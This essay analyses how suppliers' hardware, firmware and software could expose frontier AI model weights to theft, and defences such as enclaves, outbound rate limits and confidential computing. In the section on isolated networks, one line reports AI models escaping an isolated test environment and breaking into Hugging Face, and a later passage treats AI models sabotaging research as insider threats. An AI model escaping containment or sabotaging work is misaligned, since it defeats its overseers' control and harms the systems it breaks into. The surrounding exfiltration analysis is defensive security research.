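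*N* = (*W* × *p*) / (8 × *B*),

where *W* is the number of weights, *p* is the number of bits in each and *B* is the number of bytes hidden in each transmission. A model with one trillion weights of 16 bits takes up two terabytes. At one byte per transmission, it needs two trillion transmissions, and at 10,000 a second the leak would take more than six years. Data-centre accelerators also don't normally have Wi-Fi radios. The prototype did not even include an AI accelerator, because the test board was too small, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

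The hidden circuit's small size is the part of the experiment most relevant to frontier developers. A Trojan in a data-centre accelerator would need another way to send data out, probably through the ordinary network, where it could send data much faster than over Wi-Fi but the developer could also detect it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against a frontier-scale system. The established cases of tampering involve encryption machines, network equipment and ordinary servers. They show that states have the skill and patience for such an operation, but not that any state has tried it on an AI developer.

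### Why hardware is hard to inspect and slow to replace

An NVIDIA H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors. Thoroughly examining its wiring generally requires removing the layers one at a time, which destroys the chip. Even if that chip is clean, somebody could have altered others.

Testing working chips is cheaper, but it misses many flaws. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many chips with accidental defects pass manufacturers' tests and later produce wrong answers without any error message. A designer could also make a malicious circuit stay inactive until it received a particular signal, and a test that never sent that signal would miss the circuit.

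Outside researchers could help, as they often do with software, but IAPS points out that AI hardware is hard for them to study because its designs are proprietary. Firmware is easier to examine. NVIDIA's team didn't have the source code for AMI's firmware and found its 18 flaws by reverse-engineering. Attackers have also had confirmed success with firmware, so checking it is probably a better use of a developer's limited budget than searching for hidden circuits.

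Responsibility for hardware security is often unclear. AMI writes the management controller's firmware, a server maker adapts it, a cloud host installs it and the developer puts its weights on the machine. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked the firmware. IAPS lists weaknesses that involve several vendors as one of the most urgent areas for improvement.

A supplier can often fix firmware within months, but a flaw in the chip itself may remain until the developer replaces the chip. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, that hardware security features take years to develop. They urge developers to approach chipmakers early in the design process, because developers can't influence the design later. One feature they want is physical tamper protection for the parts of an accelerator that hold unencrypted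 data. Current commercial accelerators aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. So few companies can make advanced accelerators that a developer that lost confidence in its supplier would struggle to find another quickly.

Buildings are also slow to change. According to IAPS, building security features into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and some features cannot be added later at all. Companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and IAPS judges that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. A laboratory that decides in 2028 that it needs much stronger protection may find that its buildings, cables and chips were not designed for it.

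New hardware also keeps arriving after a data centre opens. In the largest AI data centres, according to Guo and Tomlinson, components fail every day and sometimes every hour. Each replacement part comes from a supplier, passes through a warehouse and needs a technician to install it, so a developer that inspects every server on delivery would also have to inspect replacement parts for as long as the site runs.

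## Whether strong internal security can stop a compromised supplier

A developer could vet its staff carefully, patch its machines promptly and still lose its weights through a supplier. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The weights have to pass through components that other companies made.
2. The developer's internal controls run on those components or trust them.
3. A capable attacker can corrupt one of the components without anyone noticing.
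4. The attacker can get from that component to the weights and bring the file out.

If all four claims hold, internal security can make theft less likely but can't rule it out. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Few people would dispute that weights pass through other companies' components, but an attacker's chance of getting them out depends heavily on how the developer has built its network.

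### Testing the premises

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, could in principle hide the weights from suppliers' chips. An attacker who controlled the chip would get only encrypted data. But the technique adds so much computation that nobody can run a frontier model this way at a useful speed. A developer could also design its own chip, but that takes years and would not protect the models it is running now.

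The developer's controls depend on suppliers too. Suppose only 20 employees may open the weights. One company's login system checks who they are, an operating system written by thousands of outsiders enforces the rule, and both run on a processor with another supplier's firmware. An attacker who controls that firmware can get around the rule without stealing anyone's password. According to the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, someone who can change an accelerator's firmware can turn off its memory isolation and encryption, and someone who can alter the chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

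The usual defence is to build several independent layers, so that one supplier's failure isn't enough to expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to the links between an SL5 developer's sites, where all traffic has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting each device in a given year, and these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.01 per cent chance of corrupting both that year.

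But devices from different manufacturers can share parts. If both use the same encryption library, and the attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of corrupting that library, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 per cent, or 50 times higher. Layering also doesn't suit every component. Encrypting a message twice protects it as long as either device works properly. An accelerator has to handle readable weights, so adding a second one from another manufacturer would only give the attacker a second target.

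It is harder to judge whether an attacker can corrupt a component without anyone noticing. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about nine months, but FireEye eventually found the malicious code, and outsiders caught several of the 2026 package compromises within hours. RAND also assumed a target with only basic security when it gave supplier attacks high scores.

An attacker who goes through a supplier has to get past the supplier's security, which may be basic even if the developer's is excellent, and can pick the weakest of many suppliers. The attacker also needs to stay undetected only until the weights have been copied out, which could take less than a day. However, most suppliers offer no route to the weights, and those that do, such as the chipmakers, tend to be large companies with experienced security teams. A state could very probably compromise some supplier of a frontier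 developer, but it is much less certain that it could compromise one that offers a route to the weights when it wanted to.

Compromising even a useful supplier usually gives an attacker only a starting point. No public case shows an attacker using a compromised supplier to reach a frontier model's weights, and the intruders who reached OpenAI through TanStack apparently got no further than source-code repositories and some credentials. It is reasonable to argue that internal security will stop nearly all such attackers, but with enough suppliers to exploit, one may still reach the weights.

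### What 200 suppliers add up to

Suppose a developer has 200 suppliers whose products could give an attacker a useful start, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. These figures are invented, because nobody has published real ones. The chance that all 200 avoid compromise that year is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63 per cent.

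Now suppose that 1 per cent of compromises lead to the weights. Each supplier then has a 0.005 per cent chance of being the route for a theft that year, and the developer's overall chance of losing its weights is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

This is higher than 1 per cent of 63 per cent because attackers compromise more than one supplier in some years. Over ten years it comes to about 9.5 per cent.

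Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Assumption | At least one compromise in a year | Theft of the weights in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 suppliers, 1 per cent of compromises reach the weights | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 20 suppliers instead of 200 | 9.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent of compromises reach the weights | 63 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent of compromises reach the weights | 63 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

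Removing nine in ten suppliers reduces the chance of theft as much as making a supplier compromise ten times less likely to reach the weights. The second is probably easier for most developers because it mainly involves rearranging their own systems.

The calculation assumes that suppliers are compromised independently, but many real suppliers use the same cloud companies, code libraries and security tools. In an extreme case, all 200 suppliers use one scanning tool, and their entire 0.5 per cent annual risk comes from attacks on it. All 200 are then compromised together in 0.5 per cent of years, and none are compromised in other years. If each compromise separately has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the weights, the developer has about an 87 per cent chance of losing them in a year when the tool is attacked successfully. But such years are so rare that the overall chance of theft falls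 to about 0.43 per cent a year. Sharing a tool can therefore lower the average risk, but a successful attack on it would leave the developer dealing with 200 compromised suppliers at once.

Sharing is more dangerous when one product is both the attacker's way in and one of the barriers. Suppose the 1 per cent figure comes from three barriers, each of which an attacker has about a 22 per cent chance of getting past. An attacker who has compromised the company behind the login system may already be past two of them, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of reaching the weights. If compromising any of 10 of the 200 suppliers gives an attacker the same advantage, the yearly chance of theft doubles to about 2 per cent, so a developer would do well to identify those ten first.

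### Weight enclaves and signed code

Containment is the best answer to the argument. The developer assumes that attackers will sometimes compromise a supplier, and designs its network so that they gain little from doing so.

Thiergart and colleagues' design starts with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The developer stores and uses the weights in weight enclaves, which are small isolated parts of this network. Training and any research that needs direct access to the weights take place in an enclave. Other work, including experiments that AI models design and run, takes place in the wider air-gapped network. If an engineer there installed a malicious package of the kind that spread in 2026, the package might find some credentials but would have no internet connection to send them to the attacker.

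Inside an enclave, nothing runs unless the developer has tested and signed it. Accelerators also check the signatures on firmware and on every program. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclave, so researchers have to send even small changes through testing and signing before trying them, which many would hate.

Signing would stop malware that downloads more code after it arrives, and code that an intruder writes on the spot. It wouldn't necessarily stop malicious code inside a product that the developer has approved. SolarWinds' customers had good reason to approve Orion, and ordinary testing would probably have missed the malicious code in it, which did nothing for up to two weeks.

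Attackers may also be able to misuse approved code. To run a model, the host machine sends the accelerator a long series of small operations. Each operation may be harmless on its own, but an attacker who controls the host might arrange them in an order that leaks the weights. The accelerator's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, or the developer could combine the operations into larger blocks and verify that no block leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method is practical for the full range of training and research.

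The enclave also has to limit the ways data can leave other than through the network cable. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices and require racks that reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A chip with a hidden transmitter would be of little use inside such a rack. A supplier's technician may enter only with a continuous escort, and staff log everything the technician does.

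### How long the file takes to leave

The last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Software on the machines inside can't raise it, so the limit still works if an attacker controls all of them and nobody has noticed. The limiting device could also come from a compromised supplier, but it can be far simpler than a server, which makes it easier to inspect.

The time a thief needs is

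*T* = (*N* × *b*) / *R*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes in each and *R* is the number of bytes that can leave per second. A model with one trillion weights of two bytes each would take about 4.4 hours to leave at one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, and about 23 days at one megabyte per second.

A longer transfer gives the developer more time to detect the intruder. If its security team has a 2 per cent chance of doing so on any given day (another invented figure), the chance is about 0.4 per cent over 4.4 hours and 37 per cent over 23 days. Lowering the limit to one megabit (an eighth of a megabyte) per second would stretch the transfer to about six months and raise the chance of detection to about 98 per cent.

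The limit also restricts legitimate work. A developer would have to set it at about 63 kilobytes per second to make the theft take a year. Because text is compact, this would still allow roughly 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 AI agents producing 50 tokens a second each. A developer that wanted to run thousands of agents would have to raise the limit or send out less text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only combined results.

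A model that serves the public is much harder to protect in this way. If it produced a million tokens per second, the limit would have to be at least four megabytes per second, and a thief who could use all of it would have the file in about six days. The SL5 standard avoids this problem because its isolated network contains nothing the public can reach. The standard is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate its own research.

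Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided what the limits on outgoing data should be, and they acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A thief may also compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can weaken such limits, although they tested mainly small open-weight models. A developer should therefore set its limit well below what the full file size would suggest.

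Isolation also creates a problem for developers that train one model across several data centres. Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and have asked for ideas. A developer racing its rivals would find these restrictions very hard to accept.

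### What can still get into an isolated network

An isolated network still needs new code, training data, firmware updates and replacement parts, most of which come from suppliers. Under the SL5 standard, outside data first goes to a separate staging area for screening. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods for detecting malicious content in data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

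RAND's experts also thought an air gap could be crossed. Nevo and colleagues give digital access to air-gapped networks a score of 2 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, and 4, or a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These scores are more relevant to a well-defended laboratory than most of the others, because when the experts scored an attack on a specific defence, they assumed the target had that defence.

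The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky reported that the first five organisations infected were Iranian companies that worked on industrial control systems or supplied parts for them. The attackers apparently expected one of these companies to carry the worm into the plant, probably on a USB drive. Press reports attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

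Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get into an isolated site through its suppliers. It is much weaker evidence that a state could steal weights from such a site, because the worm only had to break machines, not send terabytes back out. A limit on outbound data would therefore be a serious obstacle to a thief, even though it would not have stopped Stuxnet.

Isolation also depends on software and equipment from suppliers. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

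In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can build SL5 facilities for running trained models today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials rather than general use. It also urges developers to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody has yet tested the whole design against an attacker.

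### Confidential computing

An enclave makes it hard to take the weights out, but many machines inside it can still read them. Confidential computing reduces the number of components that can read the weights.

During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each accelerator a secret key that identifies it. When the accelerator starts, it records which firmware and software it has loaded and signs the record with this key to produce an attestation. A server that holds the developer's decryption key checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the accelerator is genuine and is running approved software. The accelerator then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts whatever it sends back.

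With this protection in place, neither a cloud host's staff nor an intruder in its systems could read the weights, even if they controlled the hypervisor. This would remove much of the risk of renting machines. Nevo and colleagues found overwhelming agreement among their experts that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use. When RAND (2024) announced the study, it listed confidential computing among several measures that were not yet widespread but that developers could introduce within a year.

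According to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft and OpenAI are still working to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer users' questions, as are Amazon and Anthropic. There is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers' chips. Most of the work concerns running models rather than training them, even though training exposes the same weights for months.

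NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that they fall short of what SL5 requires. A Blackwell chip depends on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeated that area's protection might defeat the accelerator's as well. The accelerator's protection may also fail against a technician with the right tools, since chipmakers don't build commercial accelerators to withstand physical attacks.

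Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory no matter what software the host runs. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor. They also want the connections between accelerators encrypted, because the data passing over them could reveal parts of the model.

Even perfect confidential computing would leave the developer dependent on the chipmaker, which installs the identity keys, writes the firmware and, by default, manages the keys behind the attestations. An attacker inside the chipmaker could use those powers to make a compromised accelerator produce a valid attestation, and the developer's server would then send that accelerator the decryption key. Signed software updates have the same weakness, because an attacker inside the supplier could sign a malicious update.

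### Hardware built only to hold weights

*AI Security Priorities* warns that today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised. The paper proposes replacing them with a single tamper-resistant device, a "secure weight module", that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. Banks already keep encryption keys in devices that work on this principle, which let the bank's computers use a key without being able to copy it.

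The proposed module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. The developer would write the weights once to a dedicated part of the module's memory. Questions and answers would go in a separate part, and fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from passing into it. The chip would have only the instructions it needed to run a model, with no general command for copying data. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed an invalid operation.

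A device this simple might also allow formal verification, in which designers would prove mathematically that no sequence of instructions can extract the weights. The developer would then no longer have to guess which instructions an attacker might try. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator with billions of transistors. It would also apply only to the design, so the developer would still have to make sure that the factory had built the device faithfully.

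The full module is likely to be several years away. Leading firms estimate that it would take between 18 months and four years just to develop tamper resistance strong enough to withstand state attackers. The module would also have to run large models without much slowdown, and the paper suggests keeping this below 10 per cent.

A module that only runs models can't protect the weights during training, when they change constantly. It also couldn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. And a company would still have to design and manufacture the module, and that supplier could betray the developer or be compromised. But checking one simple device and the few companies behind it is far easier than checking dozens of complicated components.

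### How far the experts disagree

Nobody has tested these protections together against a top-priority state operation, so estimates of how well they would work rest on expert judgement. RAND's experts were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5.

The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down research or damage a company's culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Limits on outgoing data divided them just as much. They agreed more easily on which measures belonged at each level than on which mattered most.

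Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and if they are right, developers could be fairly safe soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that RAND says a developer could introduce within six to 12 months. However, RAND designed them to stop organised criminals and insiders, and does not claim they would stop states. Other experts thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In that case, enclaves and special hardware would still help against weaker attackers, but would not keep the weights from a determined state.

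States got into Microsoft through an old signing key and a forgotten test account, which suggests that basic security done properly would stop many real attacks. But a state with easy ways in has no reason to use its best methods, so the public record may be a poor guide to what it could do to a well-defended laboratory, and Stuxnet suggests that it could do a great deal.

The disagreement greatly changes the estimated risk. If a developer has 200 suppliers, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, an optimist who thinks that one compromise in 10,000 would reach the weights should put the yearly chance of theft at about 0.01 per cent. A pessimist who thinks that half of compromises would reach them, because the attackers are the most capable states, should put it at about 39 per cent.

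## Why a developer cannot make everything itself

If attackers can reach the weights through suppliers, a developer might try to replace each supplier's product or service with one it makes and runs itself. RAND's benchmark for SL5 seems to point toward this approach. Its summary calls for strong limits on software and hardware providers, "e.g., only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source".

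The detailed benchmark is less strict than the summary. A developer may use software that a reliable source has recommended, regardless of who wrote it. It may also buy hardware if such a source recommends it and vetting is continuous. RAND gives the national security community as an example of a reliable source, which might write some of the software or supply a short list of trusted hardware makers. In principle, a developer could meet the requirement with NVIDIA accelerators and Linux if the right agency approved both.

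Without this alternative, probably nobody could meet the benchmark. RAND left out measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, so it would surely have left out a rule that each laboratory must make its own chips.

A developer that relies on official approval still has to trust the agency's judgement. An agency may know about attacks that never became public, which makes its advice valuable. But it can be wrong, and the SolarWinds attack affected even the Pentagon and CISA. It may also have its own interests. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, for example, so a CIA recommendation would have served the company's customers badly.

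The case against a developer making everything itself to avoid relying on others rests on three claims: it would have to own every layer that can expose the weights, it couldn't own them all and still keep up with its rivals, and its own products wouldn't automatically be safer than the ones they replaced. The first claim is the easiest to dispute.

### A small trusted core

In the earlier hypothetical example of 200 suppliers, replacing one average supplier would lower the yearly chance of theft by only 0.005 percentage points, so most suppliers are not worth replacing. A developer might do better to reduce the number of components that can reach the weights, make or check all of those components, and buy the rest.

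Existing proposals already tend towards this approach. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants any code that touches the weights to use as little outside code as possible. The weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose would contain only the software they need. Under their draft standard, developers would custom-build only critical components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and would keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that they can maintain them.

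In 2009, researchers in Australia mathematically proved the correctness of the seL4 microkernel, a minimal operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. A developer could fund many projects of that size, but a machine that trains a frontier model also needs accelerator drivers, mathematical libraries and software to coordinate thousands of chips. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict review required at SL4 because they have so many dependencies, and that securing them or building an alternative in-house would take "a very significant effort".

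Even a tiny software core would run on an accelerator. The SL5 standard requires the accelerator's firmware to carry the manufacturer's signature, so a developer could install its own firmware only by persuading the manufacturer to sign it or by designing the chip itself.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the similar problem of building a data centre that rival states could all trust. It suggests that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. The small-core objection is therefore strong against the claim that a developer must own most of its software and office equipment, but much weaker against the claim that it must trust whoever makes the accelerator.

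### The companies behind an accelerator

Several steps in making an AI chip depend on one company or a handful of them.

| Step | Leading companies | Approximate share | Could a hostile supplier expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | NVIDIA | 80 to 90 per cent of the open market in many 2025 estimates | Yes, through the circuit or the firmware |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Three-quarters between them | Perhaps, by altering a customer's design |
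| Fabrication | TSMC | 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue, and more for the most advanced chips | Perhaps, by altering the circuit |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100 per cent | Hardly |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung | 62, 21 and 17 per cent | Only with help from another component |

The fabrication figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce and the memory figures from its competitor Counterpoint, and they all cover the second quarter of 2025. The memory makers' shares change considerably from quarter to quarter. NVIDIA's share is lower if analysts count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

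A developer that built its own advanced chip factory still wouldn't be making everything itself, because it would have to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML. These machines print the finest features of a chip with very short-wavelength light, and ASML, a Dutch company, is their only commercial maker. A developer wouldn't need to replace ASML for security, since ASML never handles a customer's weights and would struggle to plant a useful circuit through a machine that prints whatever pattern the factory gives it.

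The factory would also take years. TSMC, which already knew how to make the chips, announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Intel has made chips for more than half a century, yet its manufacturing business lost about $13 billion in 2024 as it tried to catch up.

Under pressure from American export controls, China has spent tens of billions of dollars trying to replace foreign chip suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. An AI company starting today with less money and no state backing would presumably take longer.

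A delay of that length would be very costly. If the best accelerators doubled in performance every two years (a rate assumed for illustration) and a developer's own factory ran five years behind TSMC, the developer would need nearly six times as many chips, and the power to run them, to train the same model as a rival using TSMC's best chips.

Open designs would make a chip easier to check but wouldn't close this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that open-source processors perform far worse than leading AI hardware. Its example, OpenTitan, is a design for a small security chip not meant for training models, so it mainly shows how little open hardware exists for that purpose. The paper also says that confidence in an AI data centre would require trusting that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness, and that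 establishing this trust might take years of collaboration.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to use a diverse set of suppliers "where feasible", and to add other protections where there are too few suppliers to choose from.

### The amount of code

A developer doesn't need a factory to write its own software, but it would have to write a lot of it. According to Nevo, leading AI laboratories can have codebases of "up to billions of lines of code". He links to an article about Google, which had about two billion lines in 2015, covering everything from its search engine to its maps. A younger company that makes only AI models should need far fewer.

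The Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, passed 40 million lines in early 2025. Much of that is drivers for hardware that any one server doesn't have, so a developer could leave most of it out. It would still have to replace compilers, network software, storage systems and the libraries that do the model's arithmetic. In total, it would probably have to write millions of lines. That is too much for a security team to write alongside its other work, but a company that spends billions of dollars a year could easily afford it.

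Before AI tools could write much of the code, time would have been the bigger obstacle. Engineers who spend three years replacing working software are not improving the next model, while a rival that keeps its existing software can use that time to improve its own.

### Flaws in home-made products

Even if a developer managed to replace its suppliers, its engineers could make the same mistakes as the suppliers' engineers, and fewer people would be looking for those mistakes.

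In its SL1 benchmark, RAND warns organisations against writing their own login infrastructure, because the attempt is "more likely to introduce unintended vulnerabilities than fix known ones". This warning applies to organisations whose investment in security is close to SL1 or SL2. From SL3 upwards, RAND favours more in-house work, built on well-established infrastructure. A frontier developer is roughly at the point where the advice changes, so the warning is a reason for it to build carefully and keep the proven parts, not to avoid in-house tools altogether.

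Microsoft is a better test because it has far more experience writing security software than any AI developer. In 2023, its own login system accepted the Chinese group's false tokens because of mistakes Microsoft had made.

A developer that took over a supplier's work would also take on its staff. NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML together employed about 160,000 people at the end of 2024. If a developer absorbed their work, it could vet and monitor these people, but it would also have far more insiders to worry about. RAND describes states that train agents before they apply for jobs, and that can use the same agents against many companies because employers look for similar qualities. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think developers may need the government's help even with their current staff.

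### Thompson's compiler

A deeper difficulty is that a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions, can add instructions that appear nowhere in that code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's example was the Unix login program. He described a compiler that detected when it was compiling this program and added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but the change would be visible in the compiler's source. Thompson therefore made the compiler also detect when it was compiling a compiler, and add both changes to the result.

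He could then delete the changes from the compiler's source. The working compiler on the machine would still contain the trick and would pass it on to any new compiler that someone used it to build from the clean source. Reading every line of source code on the system would not have revealed it.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His example shows how much a developer would have to make itself to meet that standard. If it writes its own operating system but translates it with somebody else's compiler, the compiler's makers can still decide what the operating system does. If it writes its own compiler, it needs an existing compiler to translate that one. Thompson added that the lower the level at which someone hides a malicious change, the harder it is to find, and that a change inside the processor would be almost impossible to detect.

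Attackers have since used a simpler version of the idea. In 2015 many Chinese programmers downloaded Apple's programming tools from unofficial sites because the official download was slow. These copies added malicious code to the apps built with them, even though the programmers' own source code was clean, and some of the apps reached Apple's App Store.

Thompson's argument has less force against software than it did in 1984, because there is now a way to check a compiler without having to write one. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a method called diverse double-compiling in the 2000s:

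1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two files should match. A mismatch is a reason to investigate. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden change. Having several suppliers therefore helps, because an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways.

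In 2023, volunteers on the GNU Guix project built a large collection of software from a starting program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand. They still needed an existing operating system kernel to run the process and a processor made by someone else.

Hardware has no equally easy check. The design software that turns an engineer's description into a chip layout plays much the same role as Thompson's compiler, and a factory then makes the chip from that layout. A developer can't have a second factory make the same advanced chip and compare the two bit by bit. So a developer that designs its own accelerator still has to trust both the design software and the factory.

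### What Google and its rivals still buy

Google has brought more of its supply chain in-house than any other frontier developer. It has used its own accelerators, TPUs, since 2015, and trains its Gemini models on them. It also designs its own servers, owns many of its data centres, and writes much of its own software. It fits its servers with its own security chip, Titan, which checks the firmware when a machine starts.

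| Developer | What it makes or designs | What it still buys |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Accelerators, server security chips, servers, data centres and most of its internal software | Help with chip design from Broadcom, fabrication by TSMC, memory and chip-design software |
| Meta | Some accelerators, servers and data centres | Help from Broadcom, fabrication, memory, and NVIDIA and AMD accelerators |
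| OpenAI | An accelerator, designed with Broadcom | Broadcom's engineering and network equipment, fabrication, memory, cloud capacity, and other firms' accelerators |
| Anthropic | Models and programming tools | Accelerators from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, mostly in other companies' data centres |

Google has removed two of the most exposed types of supplier. No outside cloud host or accelerator designer routinely controls the machines that hold its weights. Google gained this control over more than a decade, using the profits of a huge advertising business, and it had reasons other than security, chiefly cost. Most of its remaining suppliers are further from the running weights and would have to alter a part before delivery to reach them.

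Google-branded products can contain flaws in parts made by other companies. In January 2021, researchers at the French security company NinjaLab showed how to copy Google's Titan Security Key, a device for logging in (and a different product from the server chip). The flaw was in a component from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to which Google had added its own firmware and brand. The danger to most users was small, because an attacker needed expensive equipment and several hours alone with the key.

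In October 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with Broadcom to deploy ten gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design, from the second half of 2026 until the end of 2029. Because OpenAI designs the chip, it can ask for security features early enough to add them. But Broadcom also sees the chip's design in detail, and OpenAI announced large deals for NVIDIA's and AMD's accelerators in the same few weeks. While OpenAI uses all three, it has more chip suppliers than before, and a thief may need to find a weakness in only one kind of machine that holds the weights.

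A chip that one developer designs in-house can be an outside dependency for another. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, so a rival that develops its own accelerators became one of Anthropic's suppliers.

A company can also bring a supplier in-house by buying it. Anthropic's coding tool depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. The purchase gave Anthropic control over Bun's releases and staff, but Bun still relies on outside code, including a JavaScript engine that Apple develops for its Safari browser.

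### Rewriting dependencies with AI

The estimates of how long it takes to replace software assumed that humans would write the code, and this assumption is failing. In July 2026, an AI-assisted port of Bun moved 535,496 lines of code to a different programming language in 11 days. A programmer who converted 200 lines every working day would need almost 12 years.

At Bun's rate, a developer could rewrite a million lines of dependencies in about three weeks, and it could run several such projects at once. The argument that no developer has the resources to rewrite its software is therefore much weaker than it was when RAND published its benchmark in 2024.

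Bun was a favourable case because it has a large set of automated tests and its owner employs people who know the code well. Such tests are good at showing that a new version still does what the old one did, but poor at showing that it does nothing else. A version with a backdoor that responds only to a secret key would pass all of them.

Somebody therefore has to read the result. Assuming a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour and can concentrate for four hours a day, reading 535,496 lines would take about 446 working days, or roughly two years. Finishing in the 11 days the port took would require about 41 reviewers. Other AI models could do much of the reading, but the developer would then have to trust those models too.

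An AI model that writes code resembles Thompson's compiler. It turns a request into a program, and nobody can tell by reading the request or the model's weights whether it will add something harmful. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider threat. A frontier developer at least has the advantage of using its own model. Another company that rewrote its software with that model would depend on one very large supplier instead of many small ones.

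A rewritten component also needs maintenance. When the original project publishes a security fix, the developer has to work out whether its own version has the same flaw, and attackers can read the fix too. If a developer had rewritten 1,110 packages and each original published one fix a year, its staff would have to examine about three a day. The developer would also lose the help of outsiders like Andres Freund, who found the flaw in XZ Utils by chance, because they couldn't see its private code.

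Rewriting code protects against some dangers better than others. Nevo wants the American defence research agency DARPA to build on TRACTOR, its programme for translating code from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. He also wants ways to replace insecure dependencies with verified alternatives. Translation into Rust would remove many accidental flaws, but a faithful translation would keep any malicious behaviour in the original. If a developer instead maintains its own copy of a package, someone who hijacks the original can no longer send the developer an update.

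AI may be most useful here for removing dependencies without rewriting them in full. Programs often use only a small part of a large library, and a model can write the few functions they need. For example, a project that used Axios for simple web requests could switch to fetch, which is built into modern JavaScript systems, and stop installing the package. The project would then have a few dozen lines to review, and an attacker could no longer reach it by hijacking the package's updates.

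None of this helps much with hardware. AI can help engineers design a chip, but a laboratory that designs one in half the time still has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

### Whether anyone would adopt such rules

A sceptic could say that the argument about feasibility hardly matters, because no company would accept supplier requirements this strict. Organisations that ask for very high assurance often refuse to pay for it once they learn what it involves, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. A laboratory told to use only approved software could easily approve whatever it already used.

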